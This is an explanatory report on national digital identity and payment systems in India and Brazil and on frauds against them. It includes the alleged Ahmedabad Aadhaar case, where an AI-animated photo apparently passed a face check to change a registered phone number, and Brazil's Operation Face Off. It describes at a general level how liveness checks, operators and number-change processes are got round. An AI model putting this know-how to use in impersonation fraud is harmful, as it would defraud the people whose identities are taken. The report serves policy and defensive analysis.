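# AI-enabled attacks on national digital identity, payment and consent systems

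## How national identity, payment and consent systems work

Digital public infrastructure means the shared national systems for identity, payments and data sharing that governments and companies build their own services on. A bank can use these systems to check who a new customer is, and a welfare office can use them to pay a pension directly into an account. The term is new and its definition varies. The G20 (2023) framework, published under India's presidency, describes "minimal digital building blocks" that many organisations can reuse, and lists the core functions as identification, payments, and data sharing with consent. CSIS's *Unpacking the Concept of Digital Public Infrastructure* lists the same three, while OECD's *Digital public infrastructure for digital governments* adds digital post and the government's core registers.

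The identity layer establishes who someone is, and the payment layer moves money between accounts at different banks. The consent layer records and enforces a person's permission for one organisation to obtain their data from another. Payments and consent both depend on identity, because an account needs a named owner and a permission is valid only if the right person gave it.

India built the best-known set of these systems. Its identity system, Aadhaar, gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and face, and the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs it. DigiLocker is an online wallet for official documents such as driving licences and school marksheets. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between bank accounts through phone apps. Account Aggregators, which are companies licensed by the central bank, transfer financial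 records between institutions with the customer's consent. Brazil has gov.br, a single login for public services, and Pix, an instant-payment system that its central bank has run since 2020.

India had issued about 1.45 billion Aadhaar numbers by May 2026, according to UIDAI's *Enrolment Dashboard* (2026), and IANS (2026) reported 724 million registered DigiLocker users that August. Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026) reported that organisations were running around 100 million Aadhaar checks a day by September, and that UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million. The World Economic Forum's *What is Digital Public Infrastructure and why does it matter?* (2024) describes a campaign to help 50 countries build identity, payment and data-exchange systems, and a World Bank programme supporting digital identity in 60 countries.

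### Enrolment and everyday checks

Suppose a woman in India goes through the whole process, from her first registration to a loan application. She starts at an enrolment centre, because nobody can enrol online. According to UIDAI's *Enrolment & Update* guidance, the operator records her name, date of birth, gender and address from her documents, then captures a photograph, ten fingerprints and both irises. A phone number and an email address are optional for resident Indians. UIDAI then compares her biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled, to prevent anyone from getting a second number.

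At this point the system relies entirely on her papers, the operator and that comparison. India has some 243,000 certified operators and supervisors. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the comparison works. In *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, the computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee (2026) notes that the "99.9 percent accuracy" figure comes from UIDAI itself, and that India's government auditor found in 2022 that the process could still generate multiple numbers for one person. Checking each of 1.4 billion people against all the others takes roughly 10¹⁸ comparisons. UIDAI reduces the computation by first sorting fingerprints into rough groups, but Banerjee points out that this does not improve accuracy.

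In Brazil, a person opens a gov.br account online with their taxpayer number. The account starts at bronze and can move to silver or gold with stronger evidence of identity. One way to move up is a face check against photographs that the driving-licence or electoral authorities already hold. gov.br therefore relies on those older registers and on whoever took the photographs.

Once enrolled, the woman in India can prove who she is in several ways. According to UIDAI's *About Authentication*, an organisation may match her name and other details against the central database, have UIDAI send a one-time passcode to her registered phone or email, compare her fingerprint, iris or face with the stored one, or combine these methods. The organisation chooses the method and must normally obtain her consent. According to ITU's *Implementation of Secure Authentication Technologies for Digital Financial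 Services*, the organisation receives either just a yes or no or, with e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), her identity details as well. UIDAI requires a passcode or a biometric for e-KYC.

A passcode shows that somebody has the user's phone, and a biometric match shows that a sensor produced data resembling the user's body. Neither proves that the user is present and agrees, and most of the frauds that matter here exploit this weakness.

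### Faces, liveness checks and two kinds of attack

Face authentication is growing fastest. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI records 221 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in August 2025* (2025) counted 186 million face checks in August, three times as many as a year earlier but only about 8 per cent of all Aadhaar checks. The cumulative total of face checks had doubled to two billion in under six months, according to Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication Doubles from 100 Crore to 200 Crore Transactions* (2025). The method is attractive partly because it needs only a smartphone. It also helps people whose fingerprints have worn away through age or manual work, a group that a government answer to the Parliament of India acknowledged.

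To compare faces, software converts each image into a long list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. It then measures the distance between the lists and reports a match if that distance falls below a set threshold. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users, such as those whose faces have aged or whose cameras are poor. UIDAI's *Authentication* guidance specifies a one-to-one comparison between the live image and the enrolment photograph stored under the number the person has claimed. This is an easier task than searching a crowd for an unknown face.

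However, photographs of most people are easy to find, and a good photograph of the right person should match. Systems therefore add a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. In its instructions, UIDAI mentions blinking once or moving the head slightly. Other checks need no action from the user and look for signs of a fake in the image, such as the flatness of paper or the glare and fine pattern of a screen. In September 2026 UIDAI released software that puts its face check, with machine-learning tests for liveness and spoofing, inside the apps of banks and other partners, as described in IANS's *UIDAI launches Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK and Sandbox* (2026).

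Attackers can deceive such a check in two broad ways. In a presentation attack, someone shows a false face, such as a photo, a screen or a mask, to a genuine camera. In an injection attack, someone feeds false images into the software in place of the camera's own. Either attack can use a deepfake, which is synthetic or altered video, images or audio that imitates a real person.

Presentation attacks and injection attacks need different defences. Against a presentation attack, a designer can check the picture for traces of paper, glass or silicone. An injected image need not contain any, so the designer also has to establish that the picture came from a real camera on a phone nobody has tampered with. As one small precaution of this sort, the Aadhaar app will not run on a phone set to developer mode, according to UIDAI's *Aadhaar App* guidance. A liveness check may therefore detect masks very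 well but miss injected video, and its test results for one kind of attack are no evidence about the other.

### Changing the registered phone number

Some months later the woman gets a new phone number. The change matters because her registered number receives her passcodes, and she needs it to see her authentication history and to lock her biometrics so that no one can use them. UIDAI sends a notice after each biometric or passcode check, but it goes to her registered email address, and she may never have registered one.

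UIDAI offers an Aadhaar holder three ways to change her recorded mobile number. If her app is registered on the recorded number, she confirms the new one with a passcode, passes a face check and pays a fee. If the app is registered on another number, she needs passcodes from both the old and new phones as well as the face check. If she has lost the old number or never registered one, she has to visit a centre, where she needs neither a document nor the old phone. Instead, according to UIDAI's *Updating data on Aadhaar*, the system checks her biometrics and the operator signs off each request with their own biometrics.

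UIDAI launched the Aadhaar app on 28 January 2026, and the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar App sees strong public adoption and everyday utility* (2026) reports that one million people had used it to change their mobile number by 16 February. The app saves people from travelling to a centre and queuing, but a face check on a phone now does part of what the centre visit used to do. If that check wrongly accepted an impostor, the harm would reach further than an error at a shop counter, because later passcodes would go to the impostor's phone.

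UIDAI allows up to nine Aadhaar numbers on one mobile number, so a registered phone may serve a whole household rather than one person.

### A bank account, a payment and a permission

The woman can open a bank account by giving a fingerprint at a branch, or remotely with an Aadhaar passcode under extra conditions, according to *RBI notifies amendments to Reserve Bank of India*, a summary of the central bank's rules by the law firm Saraf and Partners. An August 2025 amendment, reproduced by TaxGuru, also recognised Aadhaar face authentication. Banks may identify customers by video call too, but a specially trained official must be able to judge liveness and spot manipulation, and the check must not exclude people with special needs (Saraf and Partners, 2025).

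In most of these routes, the bank relies on UIDAI's database to establish who the customer is, and on a phone, fingerprint or face to check that she is the one applying. On a video call, an employee also sees her. If the bank gets this wrong, the harm goes beyond the person named on the account, because thieves can use an account in a stranger's name as a mule account, to receive and pass on stolen money.

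Next she installs a UPI payment app. The app links itself to her phone by sending a text message from its SIM card, then finds the bank accounts registered to the same number. She sets a PIN, and each payment then requires both her phone and the PIN. India is now adding other methods. Burt (2026) reports in *India pushes device biometrics across UPI and card payments* that fingerprint or face unlock and passkeys (cryptographic keys stored on a device) are replacing one-time passcodes. Unlike an Aadhaar fingerprint check, this one compares her finger with a print saved on the phone and doesn't use a national database, so the bank is trusting the handset and whoever set it up.

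Pix works similarly. The sender types a key, which can be the recipient's taxpayer number, phone number, email address or a random string, and a central-bank directory links it to an account. The money arrives within seconds at any hour. Someone who knows a person's key can pay them but can't use it to get into their account. Both systems are designed to be fast, which also makes theft hard to undo because the money can pass through several mule accounts before anyone complains.

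Payment fraud comes in two kinds that need different remedies. In account takeover, a criminal gains control of someone else's account and moves the money. A better check of the customer's phone, face or key could stop this. In authorised payment fraud, the criminal deceives the victim into making the payment personally, perhaps by posing as a police officer or a relative. Better authentication does almost nothing to prevent this, because the bank's checks correctly confirm that the real customer is paying, with the right phone and PIN. The two can overlap, as when a caller persuades someone to read out a passcode and then empties the account. That counts as account takeover because the criminal makes the payment, even though the victim was deceived.

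Finally, she applies for a loan and the lender wants her bank statements. She uses an Account Aggregator to approve a request that specifies the data, the purpose and the period, and her bank then releases the records to the lender. The lender relies on the bank for accurate data, and the bank again relies largely on a phone and a passcode to establish that the approval came from her. DigiLocker uses similar checks. The National e-Governance Division's *DigiLocker User Manual* describes opening an account with an Aadhaar number plus a passcode or a fingerprint.

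A consent record can be in order even when the person thought they were agreeing to something else. Banerjee distinguishes authentication (proving who you are) from authorisation (agreeing to a particular transaction), and argues that Aadhaar's e-KYC blurs them. In his example, UIDAI suspended the telecoms company Airtel and its payments bank from making Aadhaar checks in December 2017. It had found that shop agents who took fingerprints to issue SIM cards were using the same check to open bank accounts without telling the customers. Because the government paid subsidies into whichever account had last been linked to a person's Aadhaar number, about 1.9 billion rupees of cooking-gas subsidy went into more than three million accounts that nobody had asked for. The customers were present and the fingerprints were their own, and none of this required AI.

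### One identity, reused everywhere

The Airtel episode shows how a fault in one service can become a loss in another. A telecom operator issues a SIM card after an Aadhaar check, the SIM receives the passcode that opens the document wallet or bank account, and the bank account receives the subsidy. Each organisation sees a valid result from the one before and has little reason to repeat the check. If a criminal gets the wrong phone registered against someone's identity, every service that relies on passcodes to that phone will send them to the wrong person.

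A second, independent record can stop an attacker who has altered only one. Google's *Add or link a mobile number with Aadhaar*, a help page for its payment app, warns users that the Aadhaar step fails if the number linked to Aadhaar differs from the one their bank holds. This also inconveniences honest people who have changed numbers. The check doesn't help with a newly opened account, which has no older record to compare against.

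Banerjee's broader criticism is of the design that makes this reuse so easy, in which "a single, permanent, biometric identifier" serves as a common key for banking, telecoms, tax and welfare. Two organisations that both hold a person's number can match their records on that person without breaking into any system. In a 2018 dissent, an Indian Supreme Court judge called this "a bridge across data silos". Earlier that year, journalists had paid a small sum for access to a portal that returned the name, address, photograph and phone number behind any Aadhaar number; UIDAI called the story "misreporting". Banerjee proposes giving each organisation its own token instead, a substitute code that works for one purpose and that the holder can cancel. A token for issuing SIM cards could not have been used to open a bank account. He points to the European Union's planned identity wallet, which is meant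 to stop two organisations from discovering that they have dealt with the same person.

UIDAI has moved some way towards separate tokens for each organisation. A person can generate a Virtual ID, a temporary 16-digit number that stands in for the Aadhaar number. But only one Virtual ID is valid at a time, so a person cannot keep a different one for each organisation, and using it is optional. Organisations that keep Aadhaar numbers must lock them in a separate encrypted store and use reference codes everywhere else. Separate tokens would limit the matching of records and the reuse of one approval for another purpose. They would protect much less against a wrongly changed phone number if one phone could still recover all the tokens, and they would not protect a person whom a caller has persuaded to pay.

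There is a serious case for shared identity, based on cost and inclusion. Pathways Commission's *Lessons from Aadhaar* (2019) cites lower transaction and co-ordination costs for government. Governance Now's *Revisiting foundations of Aadhaar*, an insider's account, says that a smart card cost about 100 rupees, needed readers and could be lost, which favoured a number checked against a central database. Being able to open a bank account with a fingerprint is also a large gain for someone who never had a passport or a payslip. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reports that more than 580 million basic bank accounts have been opened and 51 trillion rupees sent directly to citizens.

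The savings are less certain. Banerjee cites the economist Reetika Khera, who found that one widely quoted figure came from confusing the money transferred with the fraud prevented. A large randomised trial in Andhra Pradesh found that biometric smartcards cut delay and leakage in welfare payments, but those cards used a state database separate from Aadhaar. The study that tested Aadhaar's own biometric checks, in Jharkhand's food-ration programme, found less corruption, but also that 1.5 to 2 million people lost their entitlements at some point. GSMA's *New report on what India's decade-old initiative can teach* cites an Indian think tank that found faster account opening and wider access to banking, but "disputable" benefits for food rations.

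Making these systems inclusive also makes them harder to secure. A system that must serve people with worn fingerprints, no email address or a borrowed phone needs alternative ways to use it, and each is one more thing to defend. Removing these alternatives would hurt the people the system was built for, especially as biometric checks become a requirement of everyday life. Burt (2026) reports in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* that India made such checks compulsory for subsidised cooking-gas refills from October 2026.

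### What AI could change

People forged documents, bribed clerks and impersonated officials long before generative models, the programs that produce text, images, video or speech on request. The use of AI in a fraud therefore matters only if it changed the cost or speed of an attempt, the skill it takes, or the number of people a criminal can target. Each of these changes leaves different evidence in a police file or a test result.

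An attack is profitable on average when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, *V* is the sum a success brings in and *c* is the cost of each attempt. If a face check stops 999 of every 1,000 fakes and each fake costs 500 rupees, a criminal spends 500,000 rupees on average for each success. At 5 rupees a fake, that falls to 5,000 rupees. The check is as accurate as before but protects far less, unless the system limits or notices repeated attempts. Assessing the effect of cheaper fakes therefore also requires evidence about how many attempts a system allows.

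Skill limits who can attack these systems. Making a convincing fake video once took an expert, and so did finding a way through a government network. If an AI model supplies the expertise, more people can attack, even if the most skilled attackers gain nothing. Showing this in a real case would require knowing what the accused could do without the model, which investigators rarely report.

Speed helps an attacker most where the defence depends on a person noticing something. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, can work through stolen records or a chain of accounts without pausing, while the victim is asleep and the bank's fraud team is still reading the first alert. Instant payments had already left little time to stop a theft. Speed adds little against a face check, which takes a few seconds whether a person or an AI agent is attempting it.

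The number of people an attacker can target matters mainly for authorised payment fraud. A human caller can work on only one victim at a time, and only in the languages they speak. Conversational software has neither limit, so it could make small sums worth stealing from people whom criminals used to ignore. Something else may then limit the fraud, such as the supply of mule accounts, since criminals still need accounts to receive the money.

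## The 2026 Aadhaar fraud in Ahmedabad

In late April 2026, police in Ahmedabad, a city in the Indian state of Gujarat, announced that they had arrested four men accused of taking over a businessman's Aadhaar identity. Police alleged that the group had turned a photograph of him into a video of a blinking face, used it to pass a face check, and put their own phone number on his Aadhaar record. In May they arrested three more men. Almost everything public about the case is an allegation from police briefings, which do not agree on every point.

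### The complaint and the arrests

The complainant has an import-export business and used one-time passcodes to approve transactions. He had received no passcodes for two days when he went to the cyber police, according to the senior officer quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Ahmedabad* (2026). Lokmat Times' *Social media photos to fake loans* (2026) reports that he first thought this was a technical fault.

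Other outlets give different accounts of how the victim discovered the fraud. Gujarat Samachar's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested* (2026) reports that he found the changed number when he tried to use an Aadhaar service for business paperwork. DeshGujarat's *AI Deepfake Aadhaar Scam Exposed in Ahmedabad; Four Accused Nabbed* reports that he was first alerted by unusual loan enquiries in his credit report. All three accounts could be true, but they leave it unclear how long the fraud had been running before he noticed.

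Three of the four men arrested in April ran or worked with Common Service Centres, local outlets where people can use government digital services. Police accuse one of supplying Aadhaar update kits for a commission, another of passing on the kit that changed the businessman's number, and the third of arranging the video. The fourth allegedly supplied victims' details. The May arrests extended the case to Uttar Pradesh and Assam. Police described the three men arrested that month as a data broker, a student who ran the technical side, and a man who let loan money pass through his bank accounts. Police were still looking for an eighth suspect.

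### From a tax number to a loan

Police say the group first chose people who looked financially stable. They took tax numbers from business-tax records and used them to obtain credit reports, which contained phone numbers and, as NDTV reported, showed who was creditworthy. They allegedly used automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram to find which number was linked to a person's Aadhaar. They got photographs from payment and social media apps, and none of these steps required breaking into Aadhaar's central database.

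The group then allegedly used consumer AI tools, which police named as Google's Gemini and Meta AI, to animate a still photograph so that the face blinked. UIDAI's instructions for face checks mention blinking, so it is an obvious thing to imitate. According to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*, they played the videos on a screen during official verification, which would make this a presentation attack.

The camera belonged to an Aadhaar update kit, the equipment an operator uses to change people's records. Police say the kits ran Update Client Lite, a version of UIDAI's software. According to UIDAI, an operator can use it to change the photograph and every demographic detail, including the mobile number, but not fingerprints or irises. Like any update at a centre, the change requires both the holder's biometrics and the operator's. If police are right, the video replaced the holder's biometrics, and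 somebody working with the group supplied the operator's.

Lokmat Times also reported that the businessman found his "biometric details" changed, but no other outlet mentions this. With this kit, that could only mean the photograph. The change would be serious if true, because later face checks would compare the person at the camera with the new picture.

The change did not involve the businessman's old phone. NDTV reported that he never received a passcode, which fits the rules for an update at a centre. Once passcodes were going to a phone the group controlled, it allegedly opened his DigiLocker, changed its email address, completed identity checks in his name and opened accounts at several banks. The group then applied to online lenders.

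The sums were small for a group of eight people. The senior officer put the loan in this case at 25,000 rupees. Lokmat Times reported that the group's loans usually ranged from 25,000 to 50,000 rupees, and that the group made about 1 to 1.5 million rupees a year. Those figures imply between 20 and 60 loans a year.

### Gaps and contradictions in the police account

The most important disagreement between accounts is about the order of events. Most outlets report that the group made the video first and used it to change the phone number. But Asianet Newsable quotes the senior officer as saying that the group changed the number, got into DigiLocker, and only then "made an AI video for biometric authentication" and opened a bank account. She may have been summarising loosely, but if her order is right, the group changed the number without a deepfake and used AI only for the bank account.

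The accounts also differ on who made the videos and how many ringleaders there were. In April police attributed the videos to a man linked to a service centre in Gujarat, and in May to the student from Assam. Gujarat Samachar's *Cyber Cell busts AI-driven deepfake loan fraud racket, three more masterminds arrested* (2026) calls all three men arrested in May masterminds. Lokmat Times uses the term for two, one of whom is accused mainly of lending his bank accounts.

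One officer said the group worked from Aadhaar photographs, while DeshGujarat reported that they used social media images. If the officer is right, the check would have been easier to fool, because a video made from the photograph on record would match it unusually closely.

No technical account of the attack appears to be public. Police say they recovered the kit, but nobody seems to have published its logs, the video or the number of failed attempts, which would help show whether the check was weak or the group just kept trying until it succeeded. It is also possible that a dishonest operator got the request through in some other way and the video mattered less than police believe. Two international trackers list the case, but neither adds evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1472* (2026) is based on a single press report, and the summary in OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Aadhaar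 Security in Ahmedabad Loan Fraud* is AI-generated.

Police said they had told the Aadhaar authorities about "serious loopholes". UIDAI does not appear to have commented publicly. No title in its list of press releases up to 16 June 2026 refers to the case, although two entries between 6 April and 6 May are blank. The government had told parliament some months earlier that nobody had ever breached the UIDAI database, as reported in News On AIR's *Govt says no breach of Aadhaar card holders’ data* (2025). That may well be correct, but the group allegedly altered the businessman's record through the ordinary update process, which would not require a breach.

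UIDAI's *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers of Deceased Persons Deactivated* (2026) includes a minister's list of Aadhaar safeguards, one of which is a rule that people can change their details only with approved documents. At a centre, however, people can register a new phone number without a document, so the rule does not protect the detail that mattered most in this fraud.

The first four accused were in judicial custody at the end of April. The press accounts from April and May mention no plea, trial or verdict.

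### Why the phone number mattered more than a login

Fooling a face check normally gets an impostor one approval, but here a single success would have redirected every later passcode. The video therefore had to work only once, even if the kit's check would have caught it in nine out of ten attempts.

The change also weakens the owner's defences, because he needs the registered number to lock his biometrics. After the arrests, police advised the public to set that lock. IANS's *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026) reports that the Home Ministry gave the same advice in June, when it warned of criminals who collect faces through deceptive video calls. A lock set in advance should block a false face at the kit, but it is much less useful once a criminal holds the registered number, because he can probably remove the lock.

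Even so, changing the phone number linked to the businessman's Aadhaar would not normally have redirected passcodes from his existing banks, which send them to the number in their own files. The press reports describe new accounts and new debts, but no money leaving an account he already held. It is therefore slightly odd that his first clue was missing passcodes for business transactions. Lokmat Times links these passcodes to an Aadhaar-enabled payment system, which may explain why they were missing.

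Nearly four million people had changed their mobile number through UIDAI's phone app by June 2026, according to *Aadhaar App Hits 31 Million Downloads, 4 Million Update Mobile Numbers* (2026). The app would have been harder to exploit because it also requires the old number. But UIDAI cannot stop number changes at centres without shutting out people who have lost their phones, so it has to rely on the operator there.

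### The operators

In Ahmedabad, the people with access to the kits were allegedly part of the fraud. If so, the system lost what should be the best defence against a presentation attack, a person in the room who can see someone holding a screen up to the camera. A better liveness check would still have helped, because it does not depend on the operator's honesty. But a check that performs well at a supervised desk may do worse when the supervisor is helping the attacker, who can then try again without hurry.

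Police say the kit suppliers worked for commission, which one of them earned on each transaction. Another police force in Gujarat had already booked that man in a case about fake Aadhaar cards, according to Gujarat Samachar, but he allegedly still had a working kit to supply. The newspaper calls the kits "unauthorised" without explaining what that means. If they were genuine kits in the wrong hands, UIDAI could suspend the operators who signed off the changes. If someone had got a kit working without a valid operator, the flaw would be in the system itself. Each update should carry an operator's biometric sign-off, so UIDAI should be able to find out whose was used in this case, but no outlet has reported whose it was.

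Vetting cannot remove this risk entirely. There are about 243,000 certified operators and supervisors, so if only one in a thousand were corrupt, criminals could still find more than 240. The wider trade in false papers already uses similar small businesses. BOOM's *DIY Fraud* describes an investigation by the security company CloudSEK into a network that had sold forged identity documents since at least 2021. Its thousands of operators were mostly mobile-phone shops and cybercafés, and it exploited weaknesses in the Common Service Centre scheme.

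### Earlier frauds without AI

In a case reported in 2025, police in Uttar Pradesh alleged that a group had tampered with more than 1,500 Aadhaar records across 12 states. Talk With Rattan's *How a BTech dropout floated fake passport and UIDAI portals*, which draws on a Times of India report, describes a network of 200 to 300 local agents. They collected documents from customers who wanted to illegally change a name, address, date of birth or phone number, and charged 2,000 to 5,000 rupees each time. Police say the group entered the system with copied credentials of authorised operators, including silicone copies of their fingerprints.

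An Aadhaar update requires biometrics from both an operator and the Aadhaar holder. The Uttar Pradesh group faked the operators, and many of the holders were paying customers. In Ahmedabad, the group faked the holder and allegedly had the co-operation of real operators. The older Uttar Pradesh method seems to have reached far more records, without any generative model.

Police say the Uttar Pradesh group switched to forged documents when stricter verification rules were introduced in December 2024, and used them to obtain more than 20 passports. Tightening checks on one route may therefore shift fraud to another without ending it.

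A simpler kind of theft exploited the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System, which lets people withdraw cash from a local agent with an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint. According to Biometric Update's *UIDAI refuses disclosure on liveness project*, police in Nellore, Andhra Pradesh, arrested ten people in 2023 for allegedly using biometric payment terminals to take money from customers' accounts. The police recovered about 5.1 million rupees. The payments required no second factor such as a passcode, and the victims received no alert on their phones.

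UIDAI was by then working with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay on a way to detect fake fingerprints, but it refused a journalist's request for details, citing commercial confidence. Under central bank rules in force since January 2026, banks must vet the agents and monitor their transactions, Business Standard reported.

Fraud that depends on a single login, as in the Nellore thefts, is limited because the thief needs a successful fingerprint check for each withdrawal and can take only what is in the account. A criminal who has changed the victim's registered phone number can borrow in the victim's name, even if the victim's bank account is empty.

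### What AI added

The blinking video was the only step in the alleged Ahmedabad fraud that clearly used generative AI. Data brokers, corrupt insiders and mule accounts all predate the technology. Fraudsters in Uttar Pradesh also got past biometric checks without video, using silicone fingerprints.

The video probably helped the group mainly because it required so little from the victim. To copy a fingerprint, a criminal has to get a print from the person or from somewhere that stores one, whereas a businessman's photograph is usually already online. This would have let the group pick a prosperous stranger from tax and credit records and impersonate him without meeting him.

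A later scheme took far more work than the one in Ahmedabad because its organisers had to gather victims in person, but it was also much larger. Rediff's *Fake Health Camps Used For Aadhaar-eSIM Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that Delhi Police arrested two men accused of using fake health camps to collect Aadhaar and biometric details from villagers. The details were allegedly used to activate more than 3,000 e-SIMs (digital SIM cards), which police linked to frauds worth 26.4 million rupees.

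Cheaper video would not have made the Ahmedabad fraud much more profitable. If an illegal update cost what agents in Uttar Pradesh charged, it would have used up 8 to 20 per cent of a 25,000-rupee loan, before the data broker and the owner of the mule account took their commissions. Making a short clip with a consumer AI tool costs very little by comparison. The supply of co-operative operators and usable bank accounts more likely limited the group.

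AI may have mattered more by reducing the skill the fraud required. The man who police said in May handled the AI tools was a commerce student, and anybody can use the tools they named. This suggests that the group did not need a specialist in video forgery, though nobody has reported what he could do without the tools. UIDAI already knew about the threat. By November 2025 it had invited proposals for detecting deepfakes in its face checks, according to Digital India.

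### Similar cases later in 2026

In July 2026 Delhi Police arrested a man over a similar fraud. A group had changed victims' Aadhaar-linked phone numbers, then used their Aadhaar and tax details to borrow from private finance companies. According to The Pioneer's *Man held in Rs 1.6 crore loan fraud racket* (2026), police counted about 50 victims and 16 million rupees in loans. The average of 320,000 rupees a person is more than six times the top of the usual range in Ahmedabad. One man learned of the fraud only when a debt collector called about a loan of 450,000 rupees. The newspaper doesn't explain how the group changed the numbers, and it doesn't mention AI.

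AI played a different role in a November case from Gurugram, near Delhi. According to Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools*, police accuse two brothers of finding other people's identity documents online and altering them with AI editing apps. They allegedly took out more than 70 loans, totaling over 10 million rupees, from online lenders that required no physical verification. A criminal does not need to fool a face check or recruit a kit operator if a lender accepts a picture of a document as proof of identity.

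## Face-check fraud in Brazil and Vietnam

Police in Brazil describe a group that repeatedly got past face checks to take over government logins, allegedly by imitating strangers. Police in Vietnam describe a ring that repeatedly passed bank face checks to move gambling money between accounts, using faked faces of people it had hired. In the Ahmedabad case, the group allegedly had to fool a face check only once to redirect a businessman's passcodes.

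### Operation Face Off

On 13 May 2025, Brazil's Federal Police launched Operation Face Off against a group it accused of taking over gov.br accounts by imitating the owners' faces. A federal court in Brasília had issued five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants, which officers carried out across nine states. The suspects could face charges of aggravated intrusion into a computer device and criminal association, according to *Fraudes no Gov.br são mais uma crise para o governo Lula* (Cavalcante, 2025).

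The police gave few details of the method. In a statement reported by Cavalcante, they said the group simulated other people's facial features to gain full control of their accounts, including access to public services and sensitive personal data. Brownpipe's English summary of the police release matches this and refers to "sophisticated facial manipulation techniques". Neither version mentions deepfakes, masks or the number of accounts.

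Those details come from commentators. In an opinion piece published nine days later, *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, the security consultant Souza Júnior (2025) wrote that the group had got into about 3,000 accounts with deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks. Another consultant gave the same figure that June in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025). He cited unnamed investigators for the use of manipulated videos, AI-altered images and 3D masks, and added that the false faces blinked, smiled and turned convincingly enough to pass the liveness check. Investigators may well have told reporters all of this, but the 3,000 accounts and the use of AI are less well established than the warrants.

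The public accounts do not make clear whether the group used presentation attacks, injection attacks or both, so they do not show whether gov.br's liveness check was poor or the group bypassed the camera altogether.

An impostor with a good enough fake of someone's face may be able to take over their gov.br account without stealing the password, because a face check can be used to set a new one. In an article advising pensioners, Correio Braziliense (2025) explained that someone without a password can create one by phone, optionally using face recognition.

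Biometric Update put the number of gov.br users at 166 million, so 3,000 accounts would be about one in 55,000. That share is small, but it counts only detected takeovers. Each account is also valuable to a criminal because gov.br includes a free digital signature as well as access to public services. An impostor might be able to sign documents in the owner's name.

### Dead people's money and pensioners' loans

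According to Souza Júnior, the group allegedly made money by using dead people's identities to claim leftover balances through the central bank, and living people's identities to release loans through Meu INSS, the app of Brazil's social security institute. The article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios says these were payroll loans, whose repayments are deducted from a pension before the pensioner receives it. Neither writer says how much the group obtained.

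Dead people cannot notice a strange login or report it to the police. But the half of the alleged fraud that used their identities should have been the easier half to stop, because no genuine claimant could have passed a live face check in a dead person's name. If gov.br had checked its accounts against an up-to-date register of deaths, it could have refused the claim however good the fake was. Heirs would then need another way to collect the money.

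Living pensioners can notice a deduction, but many do not. In the Correio Braziliense article, which was about a separate scandal over unauthorised pension deductions, a lawyer said that small amounts under unfamiliar names are easy to miss. She advised pensioners to check their statements in Meu INSS. They need a gov.br account to log in, and the Face Off group allegedly took over accounts of this kind.

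In December 2025, Brazil's central bank opened BC Protege+, a free service that lets people block new bank accounts in their name. Banks and payment companies must check it before opening an account (Correio Braziliense, 2025). This would make it harder for a fraudster to open an account to receive a loan in the victim's name. But the service is voluntary, so it protects only people who know about it and turn it on. Users sign in with gov.br, so someone who had taken over a victim's gov.br account might be able to remove the block.

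### How criminals obtain a usable face

Some Brazilian groups have collected images of faces by deceiving people in person. In Santa Catarina, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios, a telecoms employee pretended to sell phone lines to capture customers' selfies and documents. The group then opened bank accounts and took out loans in the customers' names, harming at least 50 people. In Minas Gerais, criminals posed as postal workers to collect fingerprints and photographs. Brazil's banking federation has also warned of callers who pose as bank or social security staff and ask for a "confirmation selfie". These schemes need little or no AI, because the victim supplies a genuine picture.

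Face-check fraud has continued in Brazil. According to RedeTV!'s *Golpe do 'falso brinde'* (2026), the Federal Police carried out warrants in Minas Gerais in October 2026 over a "fake gift" scam that exploited face biometrics, and had by then identified four vehicle loans the victims had not authorised.

Other groups allegedly did use deepfakes. In October 2024, police in the Federal District broke up a group that had made more than 550 attempts on digital-bank customers' accounts. According to Jornal Empresas & Negócios, the group used leaked personal data and deepfakes to open accounts in the customers' names and register phones as the customers' own. The newspaper adds that the banks' audits stopped most of the frauds and that the group moved an estimated 110 million reais. That total includes laundered money from various sources, so it does not show what the group earned from deepfakes.

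Registering a phone gives a criminal lasting access, as the changed number allegedly did in Ahmedabad. A Brazilian case from April 2026 is even closer to the Ahmedabad one. OECD's *Brazilian Police Dismantle AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Ring* (2026) describes a group that used AI-made faces to pass telecom companies' checks, took over victims' phone lines and then reached their financial accounts. The OECD's summary is AI-generated and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how the fraud worked.

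DOL's *Golpe do sósia usa reconhecimento facial para tentar assumir identidade de vítimas* (2026) reports that by September 2026 fraudsters were using AI face-comparison software to find people who resembled their victims. The lookalike then tries to pass the victim's identity check. A liveness check doesn't prevent this, because the lookalike is a real person in front of the camera. Only the comparison with the photograph on record could catch the difference. DOL describes attempts but gives no success rate.

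### A selfie as proof of agreement

Brazilian banks also use selfies as evidence in court. When a pensioner finds a loan she says she never took out, the bank produces her selfie as proof that she agreed to it, and the judge has to decide whether the selfie proves consent.

In 2021, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the country's highest court for questions of ordinary federal law, ruled that when a customer disputes the signature on a bank contract, the bank must prove it is genuine. The ruling, known as Tema 1061, concerned signatures, but the same question of who must prove what arises when a selfie replaces the signature.

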